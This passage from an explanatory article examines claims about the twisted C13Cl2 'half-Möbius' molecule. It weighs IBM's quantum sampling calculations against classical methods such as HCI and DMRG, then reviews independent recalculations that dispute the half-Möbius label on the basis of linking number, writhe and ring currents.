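The last row gives the energy from the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), a classical method that represents the wave function as a chain of linked tables of numbers. The paper on the quantum experiment also reported this value. Quantum sampling reached an energy 0.098 hartrees below the Hartree–Fock energy, while DMRG reached 0.692 hartrees below it, so the quantum experiment achieved about a seventh of DMRG's improvement.

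DMRG tends to work best when each part of a molecule is entangled mainly with its neighbours, so it ought to suit a thin ring of carbon atoms fairly well. Piccinelli and colleagues compared their results only with HCI and the 12-electron calculation, so a DMRG calculation for C13Cl2 would be a useful addition. The only published classical energies for the molecule with 40 or 50 orbitals appear to be IBM's own HCI results.

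Belagali and colleagues' method doesn't apply directly to C13Cl2. It works for circuits with a single layer of a particular design, the unitary cluster Jastrow ansatz, which the half-Möbius team avoided because the circuits would have been too long. The method also calculates only the energy, not samples. Sampling from such circuits is probably hard for classical computers in the worst case, but that doesn't mean the samples are useful for chemistry.

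### Simulating the C13Cl2 circuits

The circuits for C13Cl2 are short, which weakens the case that a quantum computer was needed. A circuit with 5 excitations produces at most 32 determinants, so an ordinary computer can simulate it exactly by tracking 32 numbers, however many qubits there are. The 1,500 circuits with 5 excitations for the neutral molecule require at most 48,000 numbers in total. Even the 1,500 circuits with 15 excitations require no more than about 49 million, which a laptop can handle.

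The best SqDRIFT energies and the published Dyson orbital came from the circuits with 5 excitations. A laptop could therefore have produced samples from the same circuits without hardware errors. Those errors may have added useful determinants by accident, but a laptop could also flip digits at random in its samples. Piccinelli and colleagues had already run noiseless simulations for naphthalene in the original SqDRIFT paper.

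With longer circuits, a quantum processor might produce samples that an ordinary computer can't easily imitate. For 50 excitations, the upper limit is about 10¹⁵ determinants per circuit, far too many to track one by one. The researchers hope to move to longer circuits, but in the original run these gave worse energies.

### A problem where sampling won

IBM researchers have since found a case where quantum sampling is more accurate than standard selected configuration interaction, the family of methods that includes HCI. *Observation of Improved Accuracy over Classical Sparse Ground State Solvers* (2026) reports the experiment, which used a close relative of SqDRIFT on a Heron processor to find the ground state of a Hamiltonian the team had built for the test.

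Heat-bath configuration interaction (HCI) finds new determinants by following strong couplings from those that already have a large weight. It could therefore get stuck if the important determinants can only be reached through others with very small weights. A quantum state might spread past these low-weight determinants and reach the important ones.

But the researchers acknowledge that other classical solvers, designed for this kind of Hamiltonian, can solve the problem. They also call quantum advantage for ground-state energies "an outstanding open problem". Nobody has shown that C13Cl2 has such bottlenecks, and HCI's lower energies suggest that it doesn't, or at least that they do little harm.

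Bonilla Vargas reviews the evidence on both sides and concludes that quantum sampling hasn't beaten classical selection in reproducible comparisons on molecules with the same active space, crediting Reinholdt and colleagues for that conclusion. The follow-up on C13Cl2 made another such comparison and got the same result, which is more convincing because IBM's own researchers did the work.

### Did the discovery depend on it?

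Oxford's chemistry department went further than IBM, writing that calculations on IBM's quantum hardware "were essential for this discovery". It credited the calculations with helping to uncover why the molecule twists and with predicting the helical Dyson orbitals.

The July 2025 preprint makes it very hard to accept that the quantum computer was needed. It contains no quantum computing, but it already has the AFM images of the twisted forms, the switching experiments, the STM image of the helical orbital and the half-Möbius interpretation. None of the four IBM Quantum researchers who later did the quantum computations is among its nine authors, though two of them, Baiardi and Tavernelli, are thanked for discussions.

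The quantum computer also can't have predicted the helical Dyson orbital, because the team had already calculated it by conventional means and compared it with the microscope image. The quantum computer reproduced the orbital in a calculation that included more electrons, which is a check on the earlier result.

The later version of the supplement adds the quantum run and the conventional DFT comparison with rings of 12 and 14 carbons. All the team's other calculations for the molecule still use conventional methods, including those of its shape on the salt, the energy it gains by twisting and the singlet-triplet gap.

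The quantum run's main contribution to the paper is evidence that 12 electrons are enough, which is useful because the molecule has 24 π electrons. But HCI could have supplied the same evidence, probably with better energies, so IBM's phrase "out of reach" doesn't fit any result in the paper. It would be more defensible to say that the team used a quantum computer to check one of its conventional calculations.

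### Later chemistry runs

IBM and its partners have since applied quantum sampling to much bigger systems. In September, IBM (2026) announced that its team with the Cleveland Clinic and the Japanese research institute RIKEN was a finalist for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing. The team had modelled a protein system of 12,635 atoms, about 40 times as many as in the 303-atom protein it simulated earlier, and reported a 210-fold improvement in accuracy.

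The number of atoms is a misleading measure of what the quantum processors did, because they handled only certain parts of the problem, using up to 94 qubits for each. Each part therefore used fewer qubits than the largest calculation on C13Cl2. Two supercomputers, Fugaku and Miyabi-G, combined the results. According to Belagali and colleagues, the quantum circuits were of the Jastrow type. If they had only one layer, as in many such experiments, an ordinary computer could also calculate their energies.

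In July, IBM (2026) reported a similar calculation with Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the Cleveland Clinic. It covered nine molecular configurations of FLiBe, a liquid salt of fluorine, lithium and beryllium that could help produce tritium, the rare form of hydrogen that most planned fusion reactors need as fuel. Chow called the results part of "mounting evidence" that combining quantum computers with supercomputers is now a practical scientific tool.

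Both announcements emphasise a first or a record size among calculations on quantum computers. The C13Cl2 follow-up shows that a calculation can easily earn such a distinction without doing better than a classical method.

### IBM's claims of quantum advantage

On 30 July 2026, IBM claimed to have outperformed classical computers. IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* presents three demonstrations, none of which calculates the energy of a molecule. In one, IBM and the University of Chicago sampled from circuits designed to let them check for errors. This tests computing power and doesn't model any material.

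The other demonstrations are closer to chemistry but are still materials physics. IBM (2026) and the software company Qedma followed how quantum systems of up to 74 qubits change over time, and found that several leading classical methods gave inconsistent answers. IBM (2026) and the company Algorithmiq simulated an irregular quantum material and proposed a way to trust the result when no classical computer can verify it.

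The 74 qubits are almost the same number as in the first C13Cl2 run, so the kind of problem probably matters more than the number of qubits. In a molecule's ground state, a small fraction of the determinants often has nearly all the weight, and classical methods are good at finding them. But a system that evolves for a long time can spread over so many states that no short list of them describes it.

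Some of these claims may not last. Greene (2026) reported in *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* that the scientists had dared others to prove them wrong, and IBM points to a public tracker that compares such claims with the best classical methods. The researchers behind the C13Cl2 calculations are more guarded about chemistry. In November 2026, Barison and colleagues wrote that ground-state problems in chemistry are one of the most promising uses of quantum computers, but that realising this promise on today's machines "has proven challenging".

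## Independent recalculations and the dispute over the name

Rzepa raised the first detailed objection to the half-Möbius label on 13 March 2026, eight days after *Science* published the paper. In June, *Chemical Science* published a recalculation of the molecule by Wang and colleagues, seven chemists in Helsinki, Linköping and Mainz. They agree with the original team that the molecule is twisted and has helical orbitals, but they conclude that it can be understood without a half-Möbius topology. Both objections rely on the same theorem about closed ribbons.

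### Linking number, twist and writhe

If you wind a ribbon around a pencil, slide the pencil out and pull the ends of the ribbon, the coils disappear but the ribbon is now twisted. For a closed ribbon, the Călugăreanu–White–Fuller theorem describes this trade-off exactly:

$$Lk = Tw + Wr$$

The twist $Tw$ measures how much the ribbon turns around its centre line, and the writhe $Wr$ measures how much the centre line itself coils through space. Both can have any value and change when the ribbon bends. The linking number $Lk$ counts how often the edges wind around each other. It is a whole number, and only cutting the ribbon can change it. Chemists usually count all three in half turns, or units of π, so a flat ring has a linking number of 0 and a Möbius strip has 1π.

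In *The first “half-Möbius” molecule*, Rzepa describes needing this theorem to make sense of C14H14, a figure-eight ring of 14 carbons. Adding up the rotation of its p orbitals gave about 180 degrees, the same as for a Möbius ring. But the orbitals returned to their starting point after one lap instead of two, so the total should have been 360 degrees. The writhe accounts for the difference, since the calculated twist of 1.11π and writhe of 0.89π add up to 2π, or 360 degrees.

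### Could writhe hide the rest of a Möbius twist?

Rzepa asked whether the same thing had happened with C13Cl2. If the ring had a writhe of about ½π as well as the reported twist of ½π, its linking number would be 1π and it would be an ordinary Möbius molecule. Rzepa concluded that the half-Möbius interpretation is correct only if the ring has no significant writhe.

The slightly buckled ring of C13Cl2 almost certainly doesn't have a writhe of ½π. To find the writhe of a closed curve, you count the places where it appears to cross itself from each direction, treating each crossing as positive or negative depending on how one strand passes over the other, and average the counts over all directions. This average is the writhe in full turns, so a writhe of ½π, or a quarter turn, requires an average of one crossing for every four views. A figure eight has a lot of writhe because it crosses itself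 when seen from above. A nearly flat ring like that of C13Cl2 can appear to cross itself only when seen almost edge-on, which gives far too few crossings to reach that average.

A calculation by Wang and colleagues supports this. They constructed a ribbon that follows the carbon ring and the highest occupied molecular orbital (HOMO), and its writhe was only 0.06π. They also constructed a ribbon from the directions of the carbon–carbon bonds alone, and its linking number was zero.

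Treating the 90 degrees as a twist in the theorem's sense is also problematic. The twist of C14H14, 1.11π, depends on the molecule's shape and would change if the molecule bent, whereas the 90 degrees in C13Cl2 stays the same however far the chlorines tilt. In this respect it is more like a linking number, which already includes any writhe.

Rzepa ended the post with "Watch this space for updates!" but had not blogged about C13Cl2 again by 4 October, when Rzepa (2026) discussed rings of sulfur and nitrogen in *Molecular structure representation of sulfur-nitride systems*.

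### A flat ring from one method and a twisted one from another

Rzepa also recalculated the molecule's shape. He first used r2SCAN-3c, a single-determinant DFT method that had worked well for large even-numbered carbon rings, and got a flat, symmetrical ring. A CASSCF calculation with 12 electrons in 12 orbitals then gave a twisted ring with alternating bond lengths, much like the one Rončević and colleagues had found. This calculation did not reproduce the bond lengths of about 1.40 ångströms next to the chlorine-bearing carbons, which Rzepa took as a sign that the CASPT2 correction is necessary.

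Whether a calculation gives a flat or a twisted ring probably depends more on the choice of functional than on the number of determinants. Rončević and colleagues also got a twisted ring from a single-determinant method, the density functional ωB97X-D, and Wang and colleagues got one from the closely related ωB97X. ωB97X contains a lot of exact Hartree–Fock exchange. Functionals that contain none, like r2SCAN, tend to spread electrons too evenly around a ring and so favour symmetrical shapes.

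The flat ring might also be unstable even when calculated with r2SCAN-3c. In a perfectly flat ring, symmetry cancels the forces that would push atoms out of the plane. A calculation that starts with a flat ring can therefore stop there, even if a slight twist would lower the energy. Calculating the ring's vibrations would reveal this, but Rzepa's post doesn't mention doing so.

### The recalculated shape

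Wang and colleagues checked the vibrations with ωB97X and confirmed that the twisted ring is a true minimum and the flat singlet is a transition state. Two multireference methods also gave a twisted singlet as the ground state.

Wang and colleagues' twisted ring has a twofold axis through carbon 4 and the middle of the opposite bond, so both chlorines tilt equally. In the original CASPT2 structure, one chlorine tilts almost twice as far as the other. Wang's team calculates that the bonds at the two ends of the six-bond segment are 1.327 ångströms long, a typical length for a double bond. In the original team's structure on salt, these bonds are 1.405 and 1.365 ångströms. Nobody has measured these lengths, so the disagreement remains open.

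Wang and colleagues used five methods to compare the energies of the flat and twisted rings. They also calculated the current that a magnetic field would drive around each ring, in nanoamperes per tesla (nA/T). Positive currents are diatropic (aromatic) and negative ones are paratropic (antiaromatic).

| Method | Energy of flat ring above twisted (kJ/mol) | Current, twisted ring (nA/T) | Current, flat ring (nA/T) |
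|---|---|---|---|
| Hartree–Fock | 51.2 | −4.6 | 29.5 |
| ωB97X | 23.7 | −6.2 | 31.5 |
| MP2 | −66.4 | −9.2 | 40.3 |
| CCSD | 48.7 | −5.7 | 31.6 |
| CCSD(T) | 20.1 | – | – |
| CASSCF, 12 electrons | – | −3.7 | 7.2 |

MP2 is a simple perturbation correction to Hartree–Fock. CCSD and CCSD(T) are coupled-cluster methods, which start from one determinant and add the effects of moving one or two electrons at a time. CCSD(T) also estimates the effect of moving three, and is usually the most accurate of the five. Its result is close to the original team's 0.26 eV (25 kJ/mol), although that value was for a molecule on salt and a slightly different flat shape. Only MP2 predicts that the flat ring is more stable, and Wang and colleagues consider it unreliable for this molecule.

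### Does one determinant describe the molecule?

Rončević and colleagues treat C13Cl2 as a multireference molecule throughout. Wang and colleagues argue that a single determinant dominates the twisted form, so ordinary coupled-cluster methods should be accurate.

Their evidence is the coefficient of the largest determinant, whose square is its share of the wave function:

| Calculation | Largest coefficient | Share |
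|---|---|---|
| Spin-flip DFT | 0.93 | 87% |
| CASPT2, 8 electrons in 8 orbitals | 0.93 | 86% |
| CASSCF, 12 electrons in 12 orbitals, ωB97X geometry | 0.78 | 61% |

Wang and colleagues address the last figure, which looks like a problem for their argument. They explain that the ωB97X geometry is quite different from the one CASSCF gives, and that the coefficient of the main determinant falls further as the active space grows. They think its lost share goes to many determinants that are each unimportant. This is called dynamic correlation, and coupled-cluster methods handle it well, much better than they handle a second large determinant.

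The share of the second-largest determinant is therefore the more useful number. It is 6.6 percent in the spin-flip calculation and only 2.3 percent in the CASPT2 calculation. The original team's result corresponds to shares of about 75 and 25 percent when only the two frontier orbitals are counted, so the two groups disagree about how completely the last two electrons pair up. The main text of the critique gives only the largest coefficient for the 12-electron calculation, which is the closest to the original team's.

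One of their own results also suggests some diradical character. With ωB97X, the twisted singlet has a triplet instability, which ordinary closed-shell molecules don't have. The calculated energy would be lower if the two electrons of a pair could occupy different regions of space.

The single-determinant picture is much less convincing for the flat ring. Going from CCSD to CCSD(T) reduces the energy difference between the flat and twisted rings by 28.6 kJ/mol, more than the 20.1 kJ/mol that remains. The singlet-triplet gap is just as uncertain. For their flat ring, Wang and colleagues calculate 172 kJ/mol (1.78 eV) with CCSD(T), but only 0.67 eV with a simpler coupled-cluster method. Rončević and colleagues' energies imply 0.18 eV for a flat ring on salt. Differences in the ring's exact shape explain some of this spread, but it is wide enough to suggest that at least one of the methods is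 failing.

Coupled cluster is probably good enough for the twisted molecule, but multireference methods are still the safer choice for the flat singlet. Explaining why the ring twists requires describing both forms. The original explanation treats the flat singlet as a mixture of left-handed and right-handed configurations, and this can't be tested properly with a method that starts from only one of them.

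The single-determinant result also weakens the scientific case for the quantum calculation. Rončević and colleagues justified including 32 electrons by noting that the properties of strongly multireference systems can depend heavily on how many electrons a calculation treats explicitly. But the quantum calculation covered the twisted singlet and its negative ion, not the flat singlet, where this concern is greatest.

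### Measuring a ring current on paper

To calculate the ring current, Wang and colleagues imagine a surface $S$ that extends from the centre of the ring out through one of its bonds, and add up the current density $\mathbf J$ passing through it:

$$I = \iint_S \mathbf J\cdot d\mathbf S = \frac{1}{\mu_0}\oint \boldsymbol\sigma\cdot d\mathbf l$$

The second form gives the same result from the magnetic shielding $\boldsymbol\sigma$ around the edge of the surface, where $\mu_0$ is the magnetic constant. For the twisted ring, the two forms gave −6.19 and −6.24 nA/T. The net current was also about the same through every bond, as it must be if no charge builds up.

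Benzene's ring current is about 12 nA/T. The flat ring's current is more than twice as strong as benzene's, while the twisted ring's is half as strong as benzene's and flows the opposite way. By this measure, C13Cl2 is strongly aromatic when flat and weakly antiaromatic when twisted.

The current in the twisted ring is weak because stronger currents partly cancel. The inner electrons and the σ bonds together contribute 6.0 nA/T, and the mostly in-plane π orbitals another 6.1. The mostly out-of-plane π orbitals contribute −5.6, and three helical orbitals contribute −12.7. This supports Rončević and colleagues' suspicion that the molecule has both kinds of current. The cancellation also makes the total sensitive to small changes in the molecule's shape. With ωB97X, the total ranges from −6.2 to −10.0 nA/T depending on which method Wang and colleagues used to optimise the geometry.

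### Why the two groups disagree about aromaticity

The original team found the opposite trend for an isolated molecule. In their NICS calculations, the flat singlet is weakly antiaromatic and the twisted one is weakly aromatic.

For the twisted ring, the disagreement is small and may arise because the groups calculated different quantities. A NICS value describes the shielding at one point above the ring. Wang and colleagues added up the shielding along the whole line through the ring's centre, perpendicular to the ring, so the original team's value is roughly one point on that line. In a molecule whose current loops up and down around part of the ring, the shielding at a single point can easily misrepresent the total.

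The electronic structure method is a less likely cause of the disagreement. Both groups ran CASSCF calculations with 12 electrons in 12 orbitals and the same basis set, and Wang and colleagues still got a paratropic current. The two groups used different geometries, but Wang and colleagues' ωB97X current at a CASPT2 geometry was also paratropic, at −6.5 nA/T. Since the original team's NICS value becomes positive when they use the molecule's geometry on salt, "weakly antiaromatic" is the better-supported description.

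The disagreement over the flat ring is harder to settle because the two groups seem to be describing different electronic states. Wang and colleagues' single determinant may well put 14 electrons in one π system and 10 in the other. Both are aromatic numbers, which would explain the strong current. The original team's flat singlet is closer to an equal mixture of that arrangement and one with 12 electrons in each system. Twelve is an antiaromatic number, so the mixture should have a much weaker current.

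The CASSCF results fit this explanation. When Wang and colleagues allowed such mixing, the flat ring's current fell from about 31 to 7.2 nA/T. They trust the larger value more because CASSCF leaves out most dynamic correlation. They also report that the flat ring's CASSCF results don't converge as the active space grows, although the two currents they publish, with 12 and 14 electrons, are identical. CCSD includes more dynamic correlation but starts from one determinant. For now, it is uncertain how aromatic the flat singlet is, and it doesn't last long enough for anyone to check by experiment.

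### A linking number of six

Wang and colleagues also traced the path of the current. In the twisted molecule, it makes several vertical loops around the six-bond segment, then runs along the inner side of the seven-bond segment. To find the current's linking number, they built ribbons from neighbouring streamlines, using a method that Rzepa and a colleague published in 2008. They first tested the method on benzene, for which it correctly gave 0, and on the Möbius ion C9H9⁺, for which it gave 1π.

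For C13Cl2 the results were:

| Ribbon | Linking number | Twist | Writhe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest current | 6π | 0.24π | 5.76π |
| Current with four loops | 8π | −0.02π | 8.02π |
| HOMO | 6π | 5.94π | 0.06π |

The current and the HOMO have the same linking number. The current's is nearly all writhe because the current itself coils, while the HOMO's comes from twisting around a ring that hardly coils.

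Some streamlines make five loops, which gives a linking number of 10π. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the current therefore has no unique linking number. This is a serious drawback if the number is meant to replace the half-Möbius label, because a molecule's topological label shouldn't depend on which streamline you choose.

The HOMO's linking number is better defined, but it can't show which description of the molecule is right. The orbital points in some direction at each atom, and after one lap of the ring it must point in its original direction again, because it has only one value at each place. It therefore makes a whole number of full turns, so its linking number, counted in half turns, is always even. Wang and colleagues note this themselves. The rule applies to any orbital that winds continuously around any ring, whatever basis a chemist uses to describe it.

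Both descriptions would also predict three turns. In an idealised flat ring with two π systems, waves with zero, one and two wavelengths per lap hold 20 of the 24 electrons. The last four go into waves with three wavelengths per lap, and an in-plane and an out-of-plane wave of this type can combine into an orbital that turns three times. In an ideal half-Möbius ring, the highest filled level has 2¾ wavelengths per lap, and the basis adds the remaining quarter turn.

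### Is half a linking number allowed?

The critique's main topological argument is that the theorem allows only whole linking numbers, and a half-Möbius ring would have a linking number of ½π, so the theorem doesn't support such a topology.

To illustrate this, Wang and colleagues suggest wrapping a paper ribbon four times around a cylinder, twisting one end by 360 degrees and joining the ends. This represents four laps with a quarter turn in each. The closed ribbon has two sides, so its linking number must be an even multiple of π, and they find that it is 4π or 8π depending on how you wrap and twist it. A closed coil with four laps crosses itself at least three times, which gives 6π, and the twist adds or subtracts 2π.

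But the same test would also rule out an ordinary Möbius strip, because two laps with a half turn in each also add up to 360 degrees. If you wrap a ribbon twice around a cylinder, twist one end by 360 degrees and join the ends, you again get a ribbon with two sides. Its linking number is 0 or 4π, although the Möbius strip it represents has 1π. The 4π version is the band you get by cutting a Möbius strip along its middle. The paper model describes the path of an edge over several laps, and this path closes for both Möbius and half-Möbius rings.

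The requirement for whole numbers also depends on the unit. The theorem originally applied to two separate closed curves and used full turns as the unit. A Möbius strip has only one edge and makes half a turn, so chemists count in half turns to include it. Wang and colleagues have to make a similar adjustment, adding a third streamline midway between the other two when the linking number is odd. For a body with four edges, the natural unit would be a quarter turn, and a half-Möbius ring would have a linking number of 1.

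One can also avoid fractions by counting how many times the edge winds around the centre line before it closes. The edge of a Möbius strip winds around once in two laps, and that of a half-Möbius body once in four.

Wang and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody has generalised the theorem to ribbons with four edges, as Rončević and colleagues' description requires. This is a fair criticism of the theory behind the new label, but it also limits Wang and colleagues' own argument, because a theorem that doesn't yet cover four-edged ribbons can't show that one of them is impossible.

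### Counting electrons with the new numbers

Linking numbers would be more useful if they predicted whether the molecule is aromatic. *Chemistry with a super-twist* (2010), a post about knotted molecules on Rzepa's blog, gives the usual rule that rings with an even linking number are aromatic with $4n+2$ electrons, like benzene, and rings with an odd one are aromatic with $4n$. The post applies the rule to a molecule with a linking number of six, the same as that of the HOMO of C13Cl2.

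If all 24 π electrons are counted, the rule predicts that twisted C13Cl2 is antiaromatic, which matches the direction of its current. The rule also predicts that the flat ring is antiaromatic, because it has the same 24 electrons and an even linking number (zero), but Wang and colleagues find it strongly aromatic. They therefore count only some of the electrons. For the flat ring they count six, in three orbitals whose energies are well separated from the rest, and for the twisted ring they count four, in the two orbitals that carry the strongest paratropic currents.

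Both counts give the right answer, but Wang and colleagues chose them after calculating the currents and admit that identifying the relevant orbitals is difficult. Counting 14 and 10 electrons in the flat ring's two π systems would explain its aromaticity more simply, without a linking number.

The half-Möbius description doesn't match the weak paratropic current either, since an ideal half-Möbius ring with 24 electrons should be strongly aromatic. Rončević and colleagues never claimed that C13Cl2 is strongly aromatic, but the current is evidence against using the ideal ring as a guide to the molecule's magnetic behaviour.

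### What the critique refutes and what it renames

The dispute over topology is mostly about naming. Wang and colleagues accept that the molecule is chiral and that its frontier orbitals are helical, and their introduction repeats the original team's four-lap description of the p orbitals. They conclude that the half-Möbius concept is unnecessary, which is a weaker claim than calling it wrong.

This weaker claim is reasonable. Rončević and colleagues name two observable signs of the new topology, the tilted chlorines and the twisted orbitals. Wang and colleagues obtain both from standard calculations without assuming any particular orbital basis. These signs therefore rule out an ordinary flat Hückel ring, but they don't establish half-Möbius as the only suitable name for the molecule.

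The critique is stronger against the idea that the in-plane and out-of-plane orbitals merge into a single helical π system of 24 electrons. Wang and colleagues compared the orbitals of the twisted ring with those of the flat one and identified only three helical π orbitals, which hold six electrons. Most of the other valence orbitals are still mainly in-plane or mainly out-of-plane. The orbital just below the HOMO, for example, is mostly out-of-plane, and it carries a stronger paratropic current (−20.1 nA/T) than the HOMO (−12.9 nA/T).

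"Mainly" is a weak criterion, since an orbital meets it if just over half of it is of one type. One can also recombine the filled orbitals of a single determinant without changing the molecule's total electron density, so the number of helical orbitals depends partly on the choice of orbitals. But the original team would need to show that the mixing extends well beyond the frontier orbitals, the main subject of their published pictures.

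They don't appear to have published a reply. The only other theoretical paper on C13Cl2 from 2026 seems to be the follow-up by Piccinelli and colleagues, which several of the original authors co-wrote. It came out three months before the critique and states that the π-orbital basis "twists by 90°", without mentioning that other bases are possible. Repeating Wang and colleagues' comparison with the original multireference wave function would show how much of the π system is helical.
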